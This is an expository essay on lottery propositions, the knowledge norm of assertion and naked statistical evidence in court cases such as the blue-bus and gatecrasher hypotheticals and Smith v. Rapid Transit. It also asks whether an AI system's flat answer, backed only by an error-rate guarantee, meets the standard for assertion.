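# Lottery Propositions, Naked Statistical Evidence and Assertions Backed by Error-Rate Guarantees

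## Background: knowledge, evidence and flat assertion

A lottery proposition is a highly probable claim supported only by the odds. The standard example is "this ticket has lost", said of a ticket in a large, fair lottery whose holder has not heard the result. Many philosophers think that nobody can know such a claim from the odds alone (Ebert et al. 2018 list a good number of them). Lawyers have a similar worry about naked statistical evidence, which is evidence about a particular case that consists only of a frequency in a group the case belongs to. More recently, AI researchers have built systems whose answers come with a mathematical bound on how often they are wrong, which looks like the same sort of support.

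Here are three cases side by side:

- A woman holds one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with a single winner. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She says, "My ticket has lost."
- A bus injures a pedestrian and drives off, and nobody can say whose bus it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. On the strength of that figure alone, the pedestrian asks a court to find that a blue bus caused the crash.
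- A patient asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the system answers "Yes". Its developer releases the answer because it came from a procedure that errs, under certain assumptions, at most 1% of the time.

The ticket holder's claim has a probability of 0.99999995, yet she seems to have said more than she was entitled to. The pedestrian's claim is much less probable, but a civil court is supposed to require only a "preponderance of the evidence", which *Legal Probabilism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains can be read as a probability above .5. Most people still balk at the verdict. It is less clear whether the AI system's answer belongs with these two claims. If it does, a better error rate may not solve the problem, since longer odds don't seem to solve it for the ticket holder. The question is what a claim needs besides a high probability.

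### Knowledge and luck

One candidate is knowledge that something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim. *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional account, on which a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they have justification for believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

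Requiring justification doesn't rule out every belief that is true by luck. Around 770 CE, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and happen to find water there under a rock. They had a decent reason to believe there was water, and their belief was true, but they didn't know it. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963. Epistemologists have since proposed many repairs, and none has won wide acceptance. Most share the rough idea that knowledge is true belief that is not right by luck.

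In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) compared two people with beliefs about a lottery. Alfred believes that Bert will lose because Bert holds only five of the hundred tickets. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub, and the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. Suppose both beliefs turn out true. It is at least plausible that Alice knew, since her reason guaranteed that Bertha would lose, whereas Alfred's reason did not guarantee that Bert would. Thomson's rough diagnosis is that Alfred lacks something "which would make it not be just luck for him" that Bert loses, and selling more tickets would not supply it.

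When one ticket in 20 million wins, a person who believes that her own ticket has lost is hardly lucky, in the everyday sense, to be right. So the luck that prevents knowledge can't simply be the improbability of being right, and a theory has to say what else it is. The theory also can't be too strict because, as Thomson points out, if any luck in how a person came to a belief ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything.

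Most philosophers accept closure, the principle that one can come to know what one competently deduces from things one knows. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly gives the example of someone who arrives at a department meeting, counts twelve colleagues, and infers that the quorum of ten is present. If she knows that there are twelve, it seems she must also be able to know that there are at least ten. A few philosophers, most notably Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, deny that closure holds without exception. Closure extends the problem of lottery propositions well beyond lotteries, because many everyday claims about the future imply that a particular ticket will lose.

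Closure is harder to defend for deductions from many premises. Suppose a system gives a hundred independent answers, each with a .99 probability of being right. The probability that all hundred are right is .99¹⁰⁰, or about .37. If a probability of .99 were enough for a true belief to be knowledge, a person could know each answer and, by closure, also know their conjunction, which is more likely false than true. Anyone who wants to keep closure for many premises therefore has a reason to deny that knowledge is true belief above some threshold of probability short of 1.

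### Flat assertion and the knowledge norm

A flat assertion is a statement made without a qualifier such as "probably". DeRose (1996) observes in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* that a lottery ticket holder can say "It's probably a loser", or even "It's all but certain that it's a loser", and nobody will object. But she seems to be in no position to say "It's a loser."

DeRose's explanation is that people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it. Timothy Williamson turned this idea into a rule, now called the knowledge norm of assertion, which says that one should assert something only if one knows it. The rule makes knowledge a necessary condition for proper assertion, so it does not oblige people to say everything they know, and the ordinary demands of tact and prudence still apply.

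The best evidence for the knowledge norm comes from the way people talk, and Benton collects much of it in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*. "It is raining but I do not know it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. Someone asked what time the meeting is can decline to answer by saying "I don't know", even though the question was about the meeting, not about anyone's knowledge. A listener can respond to almost any assertion with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't dismiss the question by saying she never claimed to know. People who don't know something hedge, as in "Amia went home early, I think."

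Benton puts little weight on lotteries in this case for the norm, since he concedes that some people, including some who defend the norm, feel no strong objection to a flat "my ticket will lose". That helps anyone who wants to apply the norm to lotteries, because using the norm to explain what is wrong with the ticket holder's statement would be close to circular if lottery judgments were the main evidence for it.

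A common objection to the knowledge norm is that someone who says something false on excellent evidence seems to have done nothing wrong. Williamson replies that an assertion can be reasonable without being permissible. The speaker broke the rule, but she is excused because she had good reason to think she was keeping it. Benton supports this reply with experiments in which people judged someone who had broken a rule without meaning to. About half denied that the person had broken any rule, but when asked instead whether the person had broken it *unintentionally*, participants agreed. Blamelessness is thus poor evidence that a speaker met the norm. The ticket holder's case is different, because she can see that she has only the odds to go on.

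Not everyone accepts the knowledge norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes rivals that require only truth, justified belief, or a claim that it would be reasonable to believe, and one that requires certainty. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend versions of the reasonableness standard under which the ticket holder may say flatly that she has lost, so they have to explain why saying it sounds wrong. Other philosophers think the standard varies with context, or doubt that assertion has a rule of its own. In *Which Kind of Norm?*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili treat such deep disagreement as a problem for comparing assertion to a game with rules, since chess players rarely disagree about the rules of chess. A verdict that rests on the knowledge norm therefore applies only for people who accept something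 like that norm.

Thomson's reason for caring about the standard doesn't depend on winning this argument. Telling someone "I know that p" invites them to rely on p. Suppose Alfred tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and Bert throws his tickets away. Bert later learns that Alfred was relying only on the number of tickets. Bert already had that information, and he took Alfred to have something better, such as word that somebody had rigged the draw. Thomson says Bert can fairly complain even if his tickets lost. She adds that the more a listener stands to lose through a mistake, the surer the speaker must be of having a real guarantee. Her argument concerns the words "I know", but if flat assertion represents the speaker as knowing, much of it should also apply to a plain "You'll lose", and to a plain "Yes" about two drugs.

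### From a proportion to a single case

The reasoning behind all of this has a simple form, which logicians call the statistical syllogism:

1. A proportion *r* of Fs are G.
2. This particular thing is an F.
3. So, if nothing else relevant is known, the probability that this thing is G is *r*.

In Thomson's example, a cab forced Mrs. Smith off the road at night. She could see that it was a cab but not what colour it was. Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night, and the cab that caused the accident was one of the cabs in town, so the probability that it belonged to Red Cab is .6. Thomson accepts this reasoning and thinks that, given what we know, we ought to be exactly .6 confident that the cab was Red Cab's.

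The problem is the further step from "the probability that it was a Red Cab is .6" to "it was a Red Cab". The ticket holder takes the same step when she drops the word "probably", and so does a court that finds against the company. Someone can accept every line of the syllogism and still refuse to take this step.

In 1876 the logician John Venn pressed a difficulty with the syllogism, which is that everything belongs to many groups at once, and the proportions in those groups differ. He asked whether to estimate a fifty-year-old consumptive Englishman's chance of reaching sixty-one from the figures for Englishmen, for men of fifty, or for consumptives. The problem is easy to miss in a fair lottery, where all the tickets are alike, but questions to an AI system differ. A question about two drugs, for example, is a medical question, but it may also concern a rare combination on which the system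 does badly.

The usual view is that Mrs. Smith would also need individualized evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the particular case, such as an eyewitness report. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to define it. Thomson proposes that it must have an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. The fact may explain the evidence, as when a witness says that the cab looked red and its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. The evidence may instead help to explain the fact. For example, a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would help to explain why one of them caused a crash. Or a single cause may explain both, as when a red cab hits a parked car four blocks further on and its driver is plainly drunk. The six-in-ten figure has none of these connections with the accident.

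On this account, statistical evidence can be individualized. Thomson imagines a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce looks very different from the local population. She counts this evidence as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire. Individualized evidence also need not make a claim more probable than statistics would, since eyewitnesses can be quite unreliable. If eyewitness evidence has an advantage over a good statistic, it must be something other than higher probability, and Thomson admits that it is very hard to say what.

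### Probability, reliability and knowledge

People can easily confuse the probability of a claim, the reliability of the method that produced it, and knowledge of the claim. A claim's probability is relative to a body of evidence. A method's reliability is how often it gets things right over some range of cases. Knowledge is a relation between a person and a true claim.

A method with a low error rate can still produce a claim that is probably false. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right result for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 who don't have it, 9,999 also test positive. A positive result is therefore correct in only 99 of 10,098 cases, or about 1%, even though the test is right for 99% of people in each group.

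A claim can also seem known when a more probable one does not. DeRose compares the lottery with a newspaper that prints last night's basketball score. Newspapers sometimes misprint scores, and the chance that this one has done so is well above a lottery ticket's one in 20 million chance of winning. Yet a reader who has seen the score can say flatly that the Bulls won, and most of us would agree that she knows it.

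The relation between knowledge and reliability is more contested. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce mostly true beliefs, and their view is the most favorable to an AI system with a low error rate. But a policy of believing that each lottery ticket has lost would be right 19,999,999 times in 20 million, and it doesn't seem to give anyone knowledge. A reliabilist can reply that knowledge requires more than justification, or that this is the wrong way to describe the method. Either way, more argument is needed to get from a low error rate to knowledge of a particular answer.

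### Answers from AI systems

The AI case is realistic. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that has a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, either answer a question or say "I don't know". The method bounds both the probability that the model answers and the probability that its answer is correct when it gives one.

*I-CALM* (2026), a study of how prompts can get language models to hold back doubtful answers, cites Williamson's norm and argues that when to answer depends on what is lost by a mistake or by staying silent, as well as on confidence. Its prompts therefore state a reward for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one, and a reward for "I don't know". With made-up values of 1, −9 and 0.5, answering has the better expected payoff only when the probability of being right is above .95. This is a sensible way to choose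 a threshold, but it is still a threshold of probability. If the common judgment about lotteries is right, no such threshold short of certainty is enough for knowledge.

Philosophers dispute whether AI systems make assertions. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) argues that today's language models do not, because nobody can sanction them for what they produce, though people can use them to make assertions by proxy. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) prefers an intermediate category of "proto-assertion". *The Polite Liar* (2025) sets the system's mental states aside and asks whether its outputs function as knowledge claims for the people who read them. The patient who asked about the two drugs has a flat "Yes" and a decision to make, so we can ask whether that answer meets the standard for assertion regardless of whether the speaker is the system, the company behind it,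 or nobody in particular.

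## Why a ticket holder cannot say the ticket has lost

DeRose compares a lottery ticket with a newspaper score. His basketball fan has only one line of print to go on, "Knicks 83, at Bulls 95". DeRose says his own newspaper had several times swapped two teams' scores. If a newspaper does that even once in 10,000 results (a made-up figure), the fan is 2,000 times likelier to be wrong about the Bulls than the holder of one ticket in 20 million is to be wrong about her ticket. Yet the ticket holder can't say "It's a loser", while the fan can say "Yes, they won", and adding "probably" would sound fussy.

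Once the ticket holder hears the winning numbers on the radio and finds that hers are different, most of us would then say that she knows she has lost. The announcer could have misread the numbers, so there is still a tiny chance that she has won, but it no longer seems to matter. A tiny chance of error therefore can't be enough, by itself, to stop her from knowing.

### Simple explanations that fail

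Even after the draw, a ticket holder doesn't seem to know that her ticket has lost before she hears the result. Some sweepstakes, for example, choose the winner in advance and tell people "You may already have won", and someone who gets that letter still doesn't seem to know that she hasn't. So the fact that no ticket has lost until the draw doesn't explain much about why a ticket holder can't know that hers has.

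Many lotteries have no winner. In an example from DeRose, a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and then draws one number at random from 100 million. If the number matches a ticket, its holder gets a fortune, and otherwise the billionaire keeps the money. Each person's chance of winning is 1 in 100 million, and the chance that anyone has won is 1 in 100. A ticket holder who thinks it through will believe that there is no winning ticket, but she still doesn't seem to know that hers has lost, or to be in a position to say so. This counts against the explanation that, according to DeRose, "the person on the street" favours, which is that somebody has to win and the winning ticket looks just like hers.

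Stewart Cohen proposed a more philosophical explanation, based on the statistical character of her reasons. When someone's reason for a belief is an (n−1)/n probability, he suggested, it draws attention to the 1/n chance of error, and we are reluctant to call something knowledge while we have a chance of error in mind. DeRose replies with an example in which a colleague reminds the basketball fan that papers make mistakes, gets her to admit that her grounds are only probabilistic, tells her that the risk is too small to consider, and then asks whether the Bulls won. DeRose thinks she can still answer "Yes, they won." The same conversation about a lottery ticket would not entitle anyone to say "I've lost." It also doesn't help the ticket holder to leave out the odds and reason simply that it's a lottery ticket, so it's a loser.

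Some people may feel more pressure to hedge in that conversation than DeRose does, and he allows that "They probably won" would be an acceptable answer. But even when people talk about the chance of error equally openly in both cases, the fan can say the Bulls won, while the ticket holder can't say her ticket lost. Cohen's suggestion doesn't explain this difference. DeRose's explanation is that the ticket holder would believe she had lost even if she had won, whereas the fan would probably not believe the Bulls had won if they hadn't.

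### Williamson's argument from lotteries

Williamson used cases like these to argue for the knowledge norm. Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, gives an example that is easy to break into steps:

1. The draw has taken place, and Bruce is waiting to hear the result. A friend who knows only the odds tells him, "Your ticket has lost."
2. Bruce will naturally assume that the friend has heard the result or has inside information. If he finds out that the friend was going by the odds, he may well think the friend should have kept quiet, even if the ticket did lose.
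3. More tickets would make the friend's claim more probable without making it any more proper. So the rule he broke can't be "assert only what is probable enough", for any threshold short of certainty.
4. The friend doesn't know that Bruce's ticket has lost.
5. If the rule is to assert only what one knows, that explains what was wrong with saying it.

A rule requiring only that assertions be true does not easily explain what is wrong with the friend's statement. The statement is very likely true, and he has overwhelming reason to think so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who favour a truth rule, such as Matthew Weiner, therefore have to use general principles of conversation to explain lottery cases.

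The argument is an inference to the best explanation, with step 4 as one of its premises. This looks awkward because others infer the friend's lack of knowledge from the impropriety of his statement. Christopher Hill and Joshua Schechter reject the argument, but in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief* they suggest a fair way to read it, as a single explanation that combines the knowledge norm with the claim that people are aware of not knowing lottery propositions. Neither part has to come first. The explanation has to compete with others, and Smith offers a strong competitor. If the odds don't even justify the friend in believing that the ticket has lost, a rule requiring only justified belief would forbid the statement equally well. So lotteries may show that assertion requires something that odds don't supply, but they don't show that it requires knowledge.

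### The parity argument and Kyburg's paradox

Many people find step 4 obvious, but John Hawthorne gave an argument for it, which he called parity reasoning. Suppose you hold ticket 1 in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, your friends hold tickets 2 to 999, and ticket 1,000 will in fact win. If you know from the odds that your ticket will lose, then you also know that each of your friends' 998 tickets will lose, because you have exactly the same evidence about those tickets and they will in fact lose too.

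If you know of each ticket from 1 to 999 that it will lose, and closure holds for deductions from many premises, you can come to know that all 999 will lose. You also know that one of the 1,000 tickets will win, so you can deduce, and thereby know, that ticket 1,000 will win. But the probability of that is 1 in 1,000, and you have no more reason to expect ticket 1,000 to win than any other. Hawthorne suggests that the reasoning fails because you never knew that ticket 1 would lose.

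Henry Kyburg introduced a similar, earlier puzzle about rational belief in 1961. Smith sets it out with 10,000 tickets in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*. The odds seem to justify you in believing of each ticket that it has lost, even the one that has won, since justified beliefs can be false. If you can combine justified beliefs into one justified belief, you are justified in believing that every ticket has lost. But you also know that one has won, so you would be justified in believing a contradiction, and surely you are not.

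Kyburg kept the belief that each ticket will lose but denied that you may always conjoin such beliefs. Isaac Levi kept conjunction and gave up the beliefs about individual tickets. Olsson (2006) opens *Levi and the Lottery* with a remark from each. Kyburg thought it as rational to accept that a given ticket won't win as to accept any statistical hypothesis he could think of, while Levi thought a fair lottery was as good a case for suspending judgment as any. A compromise lets you believe that some tickets have lost as long as you don't believe it of too many. Smith objects that whether a new belief is justified would then depend on which tickets you happened to think about earlier, although your evidence about all of them is the same.

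The paradox remains even if we talk about degrees of confidence. You should be .9999 confident that ticket 1 has lost, .9998 confident that tickets 1 and 2 have both lost, and so on down to zero for all 10,000. These degrees of confidence are consistent but, as Smith points out, they don't show which step in the original reasoning was wrong, since Kyburg and Levi could both accept them. They also don't settle whether the ticket holder may drop the "probably".

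An example that doesn't involve lotteries gives Kyburg's side some support. Benton's *Lotteries and Prefaces* describes an author who has researched every claim in a long book and stands by each one, but writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. That seems modest and sensible, although she is in effect refusing to believe the conjunction of claims she believes individually. If small risks can add up in this way, the parity argument fails at the step that combines what you know about 999 tickets.

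The parity argument also explains fewer cases than it seems to. In DeRose's variation on the billionaire's lottery, there are a million numbered balls, one for each ticket, and a machine that has a .99 probability of picking up no ball. Each ticket again has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning. If you knew of each ticket that it had lost, you could deduce that nobody had won, which is 99% likely. This involves no contradiction and no arbitrary choice of a winner, yet it still seems that you don't know that your own ticket has lost. Someone could insist that you can't know from the odds that nobody has won either, but the parity argument was supposed to explain judgments of that kind.

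### Hawthorne's puzzle about ordinary knowledge

The main puzzle in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (Hawthorne 2004) concerns a woman on a modest salary who knows that she won't be able to afford an African safari next year. She also holds a ticket for a large prize, and if it had won, she could easily afford one. So she should be able to deduce that the ticket has lost, but we don't think she knows that. Refusing to conjoin many beliefs doesn't help here, because her deduction needs only the claim that she won't be able to afford the safari and the safe assumption that a winner could, so hardly any risk adds up.

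The same puzzle arises without a lottery. In an example from Benton, you know that you will be in California in December, which entails that you won't die of a heart attack before then. Hill and Schechter report another example from Hawthorne, the claim that nobody has stolen his car since he parked it that morning. The claims about the heart attack and the car are both very probable, but people hesitate to say that they know them when someone brings them up. Hawthorne calls all such claims "lottery propositions", including these two, whose odds are much vaguer than a lottery's.

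There are four main responses. Sceptics say the woman doesn't know that she can't afford the safari. Others might say she does know that her ticket has lost. Dretske and Nozick would say she can know that she can't afford the safari without knowing what this entails, namely that her ticket has lost. Contextualists think the standard for "know" rises when the conversation turns to lotteries, so "she knows she can't afford it" and "she doesn't know she has lost" can each be true when people ordinarily say them. Against this, Benton reports the worry that mentioning the lottery may instead have revealed that she never knew she couldn't afford the safari.

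The puzzle is especially hard for people who use the knowledge norm to explain lottery judgments. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hawthorne thinks a solution should ideally preserve both the truth of very many ordinary knowledge claims and the rule that one shouldn't assert what one doesn't know. If the woman can't know that her ticket has lost, and closure holds, she doesn't know that she can't afford the safari and shouldn't flatly say so. But people say such things all the time. DeRose imagines owing a friend so much money that he could repay her this year only by winning the lottery. If she asks whether he will be able to, he can say "No" without adding "unless I've won". DeRose admits that it is "intuitively repugnant" to claim to know this while conceding that, for all one knows, one has won.

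### Hill and Schechter: the ticket holder may know

Hill and Schechter think that a person can know from the odds that a ticket will lose. That makes Hawthorne's puzzle easy to solve, since the woman can know about both the safari and the ticket. They answer the parity argument by rejecting closure for many premises. On their view, we find the principle attractive because we usually think about short deductions from very secure premises. Two premises with a probability of .98 each give a conclusion with a probability of at least .96, which may still be high enough for knowledge. We then wrongly assume that the same holds for 999 premises.

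They also argue that people sometimes do say that a ticket will lose. For example, Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to allow for the chance that his lottery ticket will win. His friend Jerry says, "Get serious. We both know that you're not going to win the lottery." Nobody would object to this.

When such a statement does sound wrong, Hill and Schechter explain this by a rule of conversation in the spirit of Paul Grice. A person who asserts something suggests that it is more relevant to what her listener needs to know than anything else she could justifiably say. Suppose Mary is deciding whether to sell her lottery ticket for a penny. The ticket is one of 10 million and the prize is $5 million, so it is worth 50 cents on average. If Carol tells her "It will lose", Mary may conclude that a penny is a good price. Mary needs to hear that the ticket has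 a very small chance of winning, so Carol should not say "It will lose", even if she knows it. Dan's case is different because he will almost certainly make the same decision about the boat if he ignores his ticket.

Hill and Schechter argue that Carol can know the ticket will lose even though she shouldn't let Mary rely on it, because people often know things on which they shouldn't stake very much. For example, suppose Jill saw someone who looked exactly like Jack in Providence a short while ago, and he smiled when she waved. She can claim to know that Jack isn't in New York today, but she wouldn't bet her children's lives on it.

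The best reply to the relevance rule uses cases in which nothing is at stake, and DeRose gives two. One is a lottery with no prize, held for fun. In the other, a single copy of the Houston phone book has one letter of one man's name printed in a different kind of ink, and nobody cares which copy it is. A person who owns a copy and says flatly "Mine isn't the one with the odd letter" seems to go too far, just as the ticket holder does, although no decision depends on the claim and no other remark would be more useful.

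Hill and Schechter could reply that the phone book's owner hesitates because she wrongly thinks she doesn't know. They agree with Hawthorne that parity reasoning leads people to think they don't know such things, though they regard that reasoning as a mistake. But if this belief stops her from making the assertion, she is treating knowledge as a requirement for assertion. That would support much of Williamson's view of assertion, though it would leave open whether she knows.

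### Mandelkern and Dorst: assertion is weak

A more radical response is that assertion requires little evidence. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst 2022) argues that people may assert what they believe, and that belief itself takes surprisingly little evidence. Suppose Miriam has bought one of 2,000 tickets in an office lottery instead of saving for retirement. Lucy can fairly tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Now suppose Claire has bought 500 of the tickets, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. When someone asks Jill who she thinks will win, she says, "It'll be Claire." Her answer sounds natural, even though its probability is only 1/4.

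Mandelkern and Dorst's most striking example is a game show. A contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, the host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760" (it started in 1756). Everyone knows she doesn't know, and nobody thinks she has broken a rule. But she can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." They infer that the knowledge norm can't be what makes sentences of that form absurd. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" also sounds bad, and it would be ridiculous to require people to bet their lives on everything they say. They suggest instead that a speaker has to act as if she were certain while making an assertion. They admit they don't know why there would be such a rule.

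Defenders of the knowledge norm tend to say that these are guesses and predictions, which have looser rules of their own. Mandelkern and Dorst reasonably ask how to tell a guess from an assertion without appealing to the rules in dispute. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* offers one way, which is to look at what the speaker is trying to do. It holds that Williamson's account is partly right if "assertion" means informing someone, but not if it also covers answering an examiner or proclaiming a faith. The contestant isn't informing the host of anything. Lucy isn't really informing Miriam either, since Miriam knows the odds as well as she does, and the same goes for Jerry and Dan. Bruce's friend does present himself as informing Bruce, and his statement is the one that sounds wrong.

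Mandelkern and Dorst's own theory also faces a difficulty. They think that a good assertion balances accuracy against informativeness about the question at hand. "It'll be Claire" is risky but informative. Answering "No" to "Did my ticket win?" settles the question as completely as answering "Yes" to "Did the Bulls win?", and the answer about the ticket is more likely to be true. By that balance it should be at least as good an assertion, yet it sounds worse. Mandelkern and Dorst can reply that standards vary, and that people who ask about a ticket after the draw expect to hear only what the speaker knows. They accept that some situations, such as testimony under oath, are like this. But they would still need to explain why, in those situations, a newspaper is good enough and odds of 20 million to one are not.

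### Kvanvig and Smith: justified belief

Kvanvig (2009), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also rejects the knowledge norm, but he doesn't lower the standard nearly so far. He holds that any epistemic requirement on assertion concerns justification. This fits the way we treat honest mistakes. Hill and Schechter add that a rule requiring justification is simpler than a rule requiring knowledge plus a system of excuses for people who break it.

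The reply to Kvanvig is that he still has to say whether the odds justify the ticket holder in believing that she has lost. If they do, she satisfies his rule, and he needs another explanation of why her statement sounds wrong. If they don't, his rule forbids her statement, as expected, but only because justification takes more than a high probability. He also has to explain why a false assertion seems defective even when nobody is to blame for it.

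Smith thinks that the odds do not justify the belief, and he gives four arguments that don't assume closure:

- **Knowledge.** You see a red wall and believe that it's red. If this justified belief isn't knowledge, something unusual must be going on, such as trick lighting. With a lottery ticket nothing unusual has to happen. The draw is fair, the ticket has lost, and you still don't know it. Smith thinks that a justified belief must at least be the kind of belief that could be knowledge in favourable circumstances.
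- **Surprise.** If you justifiably believe something, you should be surprised to find out that it's false. But when a stranger's ticket, number 6,255, wins, you have no reason to be surprised, because some ticket had to win. You have no better evidence that your own ticket has lost.
- **Risk.** Your belief would have been false if the hand in the barrel had reached slightly further. Nothing abnormal would have had to happen, so the odds don't give the belief what Smith calls normic support.
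- **Resilience.** A justified belief should put up some resistance to evidence against it. Yet if you overhear a stranger say that ticket 5,472 won, and that's your ticket, you are at once justified in believing that you have won.

The argument from knowledge won't persuade Hill and Schechter, who think that lottery beliefs can be knowledge. The argument from surprise applies less clearly to the billionaire's lottery, which need not have a winning ticket.

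A calculation weakens the argument from resilience. Suppose that strangers who name a winning ticket are right 90% of the time, and that when they're wrong they are equally likely to name any losing ticket. With 10,000 tickets, the probability that 5,472 won and the stranger names it is .0001 × .9, or .00009. The probability that it lost and the stranger names it by mistake is .9999 × (.1/9,999), or .00001. So once you hear the number, the probability that you have won is .9. The stranger's testimony can overcome the long odds against your ticket because a mistaken stranger would be very unlikely to name your number. If you had instead asked whether 5,472 won, and the stranger's "yes" or "no" was right 90% of the time, a "yes" would still leave you with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having won. Smith could answer that this shows only how confident you should be, which he distinguishes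 from what you should believe.

A more general objection to Smith is that Hawthorne's puzzle also arises for justified belief. The woman on a modest salary seems justified in believing that she can't afford a safari next year, and Smith wants to protect the principle that deduction preserves justification. If she deduces from her belief about the safari that her ticket has lost, then she is justified in believing that it has lost. But the odds alone could not have justified that belief, and her belief about the safari depended on those same odds. The alternative is that her belief about the safari isn't justified either, and that it stopped being justified when she bought the ticket.

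## The blue bus and other court cases that rest on statistics alone

A lottery ticket holder who wrongly says she has lost does little harm, but a court that relies on statistics alone may take money or liberty from someone who did nothing wrong. Discussions of such cases usually go back to a 1941 accident in Massachusetts.

### Smith v. Rapid Transit

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She turned right to avoid it and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run a bus line on Main Street. According to its timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip by way of Main Street. So one of the company's buses should have been on the road at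 one o'clock, travelling in the same direction as the bus she met.

The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never decided the case, and the state's highest court upheld this. Writing for the court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945) pointed out that private and chartered buses could also use Main Street, so the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture". He allowed that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, but added, "This was not enough." He borrowed a comparison from an earlier case, that a court can't find that an undescribed car made this year is coloured just because coloured cars made this year outnumber black ones.

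Spalding also took from that case a definition of proof by a preponderance of the evidence. A claim is proved when the tribunal has "actual belief in its truth, derived from the evidence", whatever doubts remain. So the court thought it was applying the civil standard, not making an exception to it. It took the standard to require belief, and it thought the chances alone could not support a belief, which is close to Martin Smith's view of lottery tickets.

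The opinion contains no percentages and doesn't mention the colour of the bus. Later writers added both.

### Three hypothetical cases and two standards of proof

The best-known hypothetical version of Smith's accident is the blue-bus case, in which one company runs 75% of the buses on the route (the figure varies from one author to another). Two other cases are nearly as famous:

- **The gatecrasher.** L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is .501.
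- **The prisoners.** In a case from Charles Nesson, as Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, retells it, twenty-four of the twenty-five prisoners in a yard murder a guard while the twenty-fifth hides in a shed. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid. Later versions usually have 99 guilty prisoners out of 100, so the probability that any one of them is guilty rises from .96 to .99.

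Civil courts require a claim to be "more likely than not" true. Ross's *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* quotes a Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, who observed that calling something "probable" is ordinarily a long way from calling it "proved", but that a civil court treats what it holds to be probable as proved. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They have not agreed on a number for this standard, and many lawyers think it would be a mistake to look for one.

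People who do want a number can get one by comparing the costs of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of convicting an innocent person, and acquitting him has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting is therefore better when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of a false conviction) / (cost of a false acquittal).

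If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they roughly are in civil cases, the threshold is .5. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is .9. If it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, as the old saying goes, the threshold is 10/11, or about .91.

By these standards, the claimant or prosecutor should win all three cases. The table shows how many mistakes courts would make if they treated every defendant alike, assuming that blue buses cause accidents in proportion to their numbers.

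| Case | Probability | Threshold | Mistakes if every defendant loses | Mistakes if every defendant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bus, 100 accidents | .75 | .5 | 25 | 75 |
| Gatecrasher, 1,000 spectators | .501 | .5 | 499 | 501 |
| Prisoners, 100 men | .99 | about .9 | 1 | 99 |

Yet most people think the defendant should win each time. This is perhaps easiest to accept in the gatecrasher case. If the statistics were enough, the organisers could sue all thousand spectators and collect a second payment from the 499 who had already paid, with only two fewer mistakes than if every claim were rejected. The prisoners are a harder case, because convicting them all would produce one mistake, compared with 99 if they were all acquitted.

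A person who sues for negligence must prove that she suffered harm, that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Courts apply the civil standard of proof to each element separately. But if two elements are independent and each has a probability of .7, the probability of both is only .49. So even without naked statistics, it is hard to read the standard as a simple threshold for the whole claim. The same difficulty arises for closure when people combine many premises.

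### The less reliable eyewitness

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine an eyewitness who identifies the bus as one of Blue Bus's and whose identifications are correct about 70% of the time. A court would have no trouble finding against the company on her testimony.

To compare her testimony with the statistic, suppose that there are only two companies, that she is equally reliable about both, and that the court has no idea how many buses each one runs. The probability that the bus was blue is then .7 given her testimony alone and .75 given the market share alone. A court that accepts the witness but rejects the statistic chooses the evidence with the greater risk of error.

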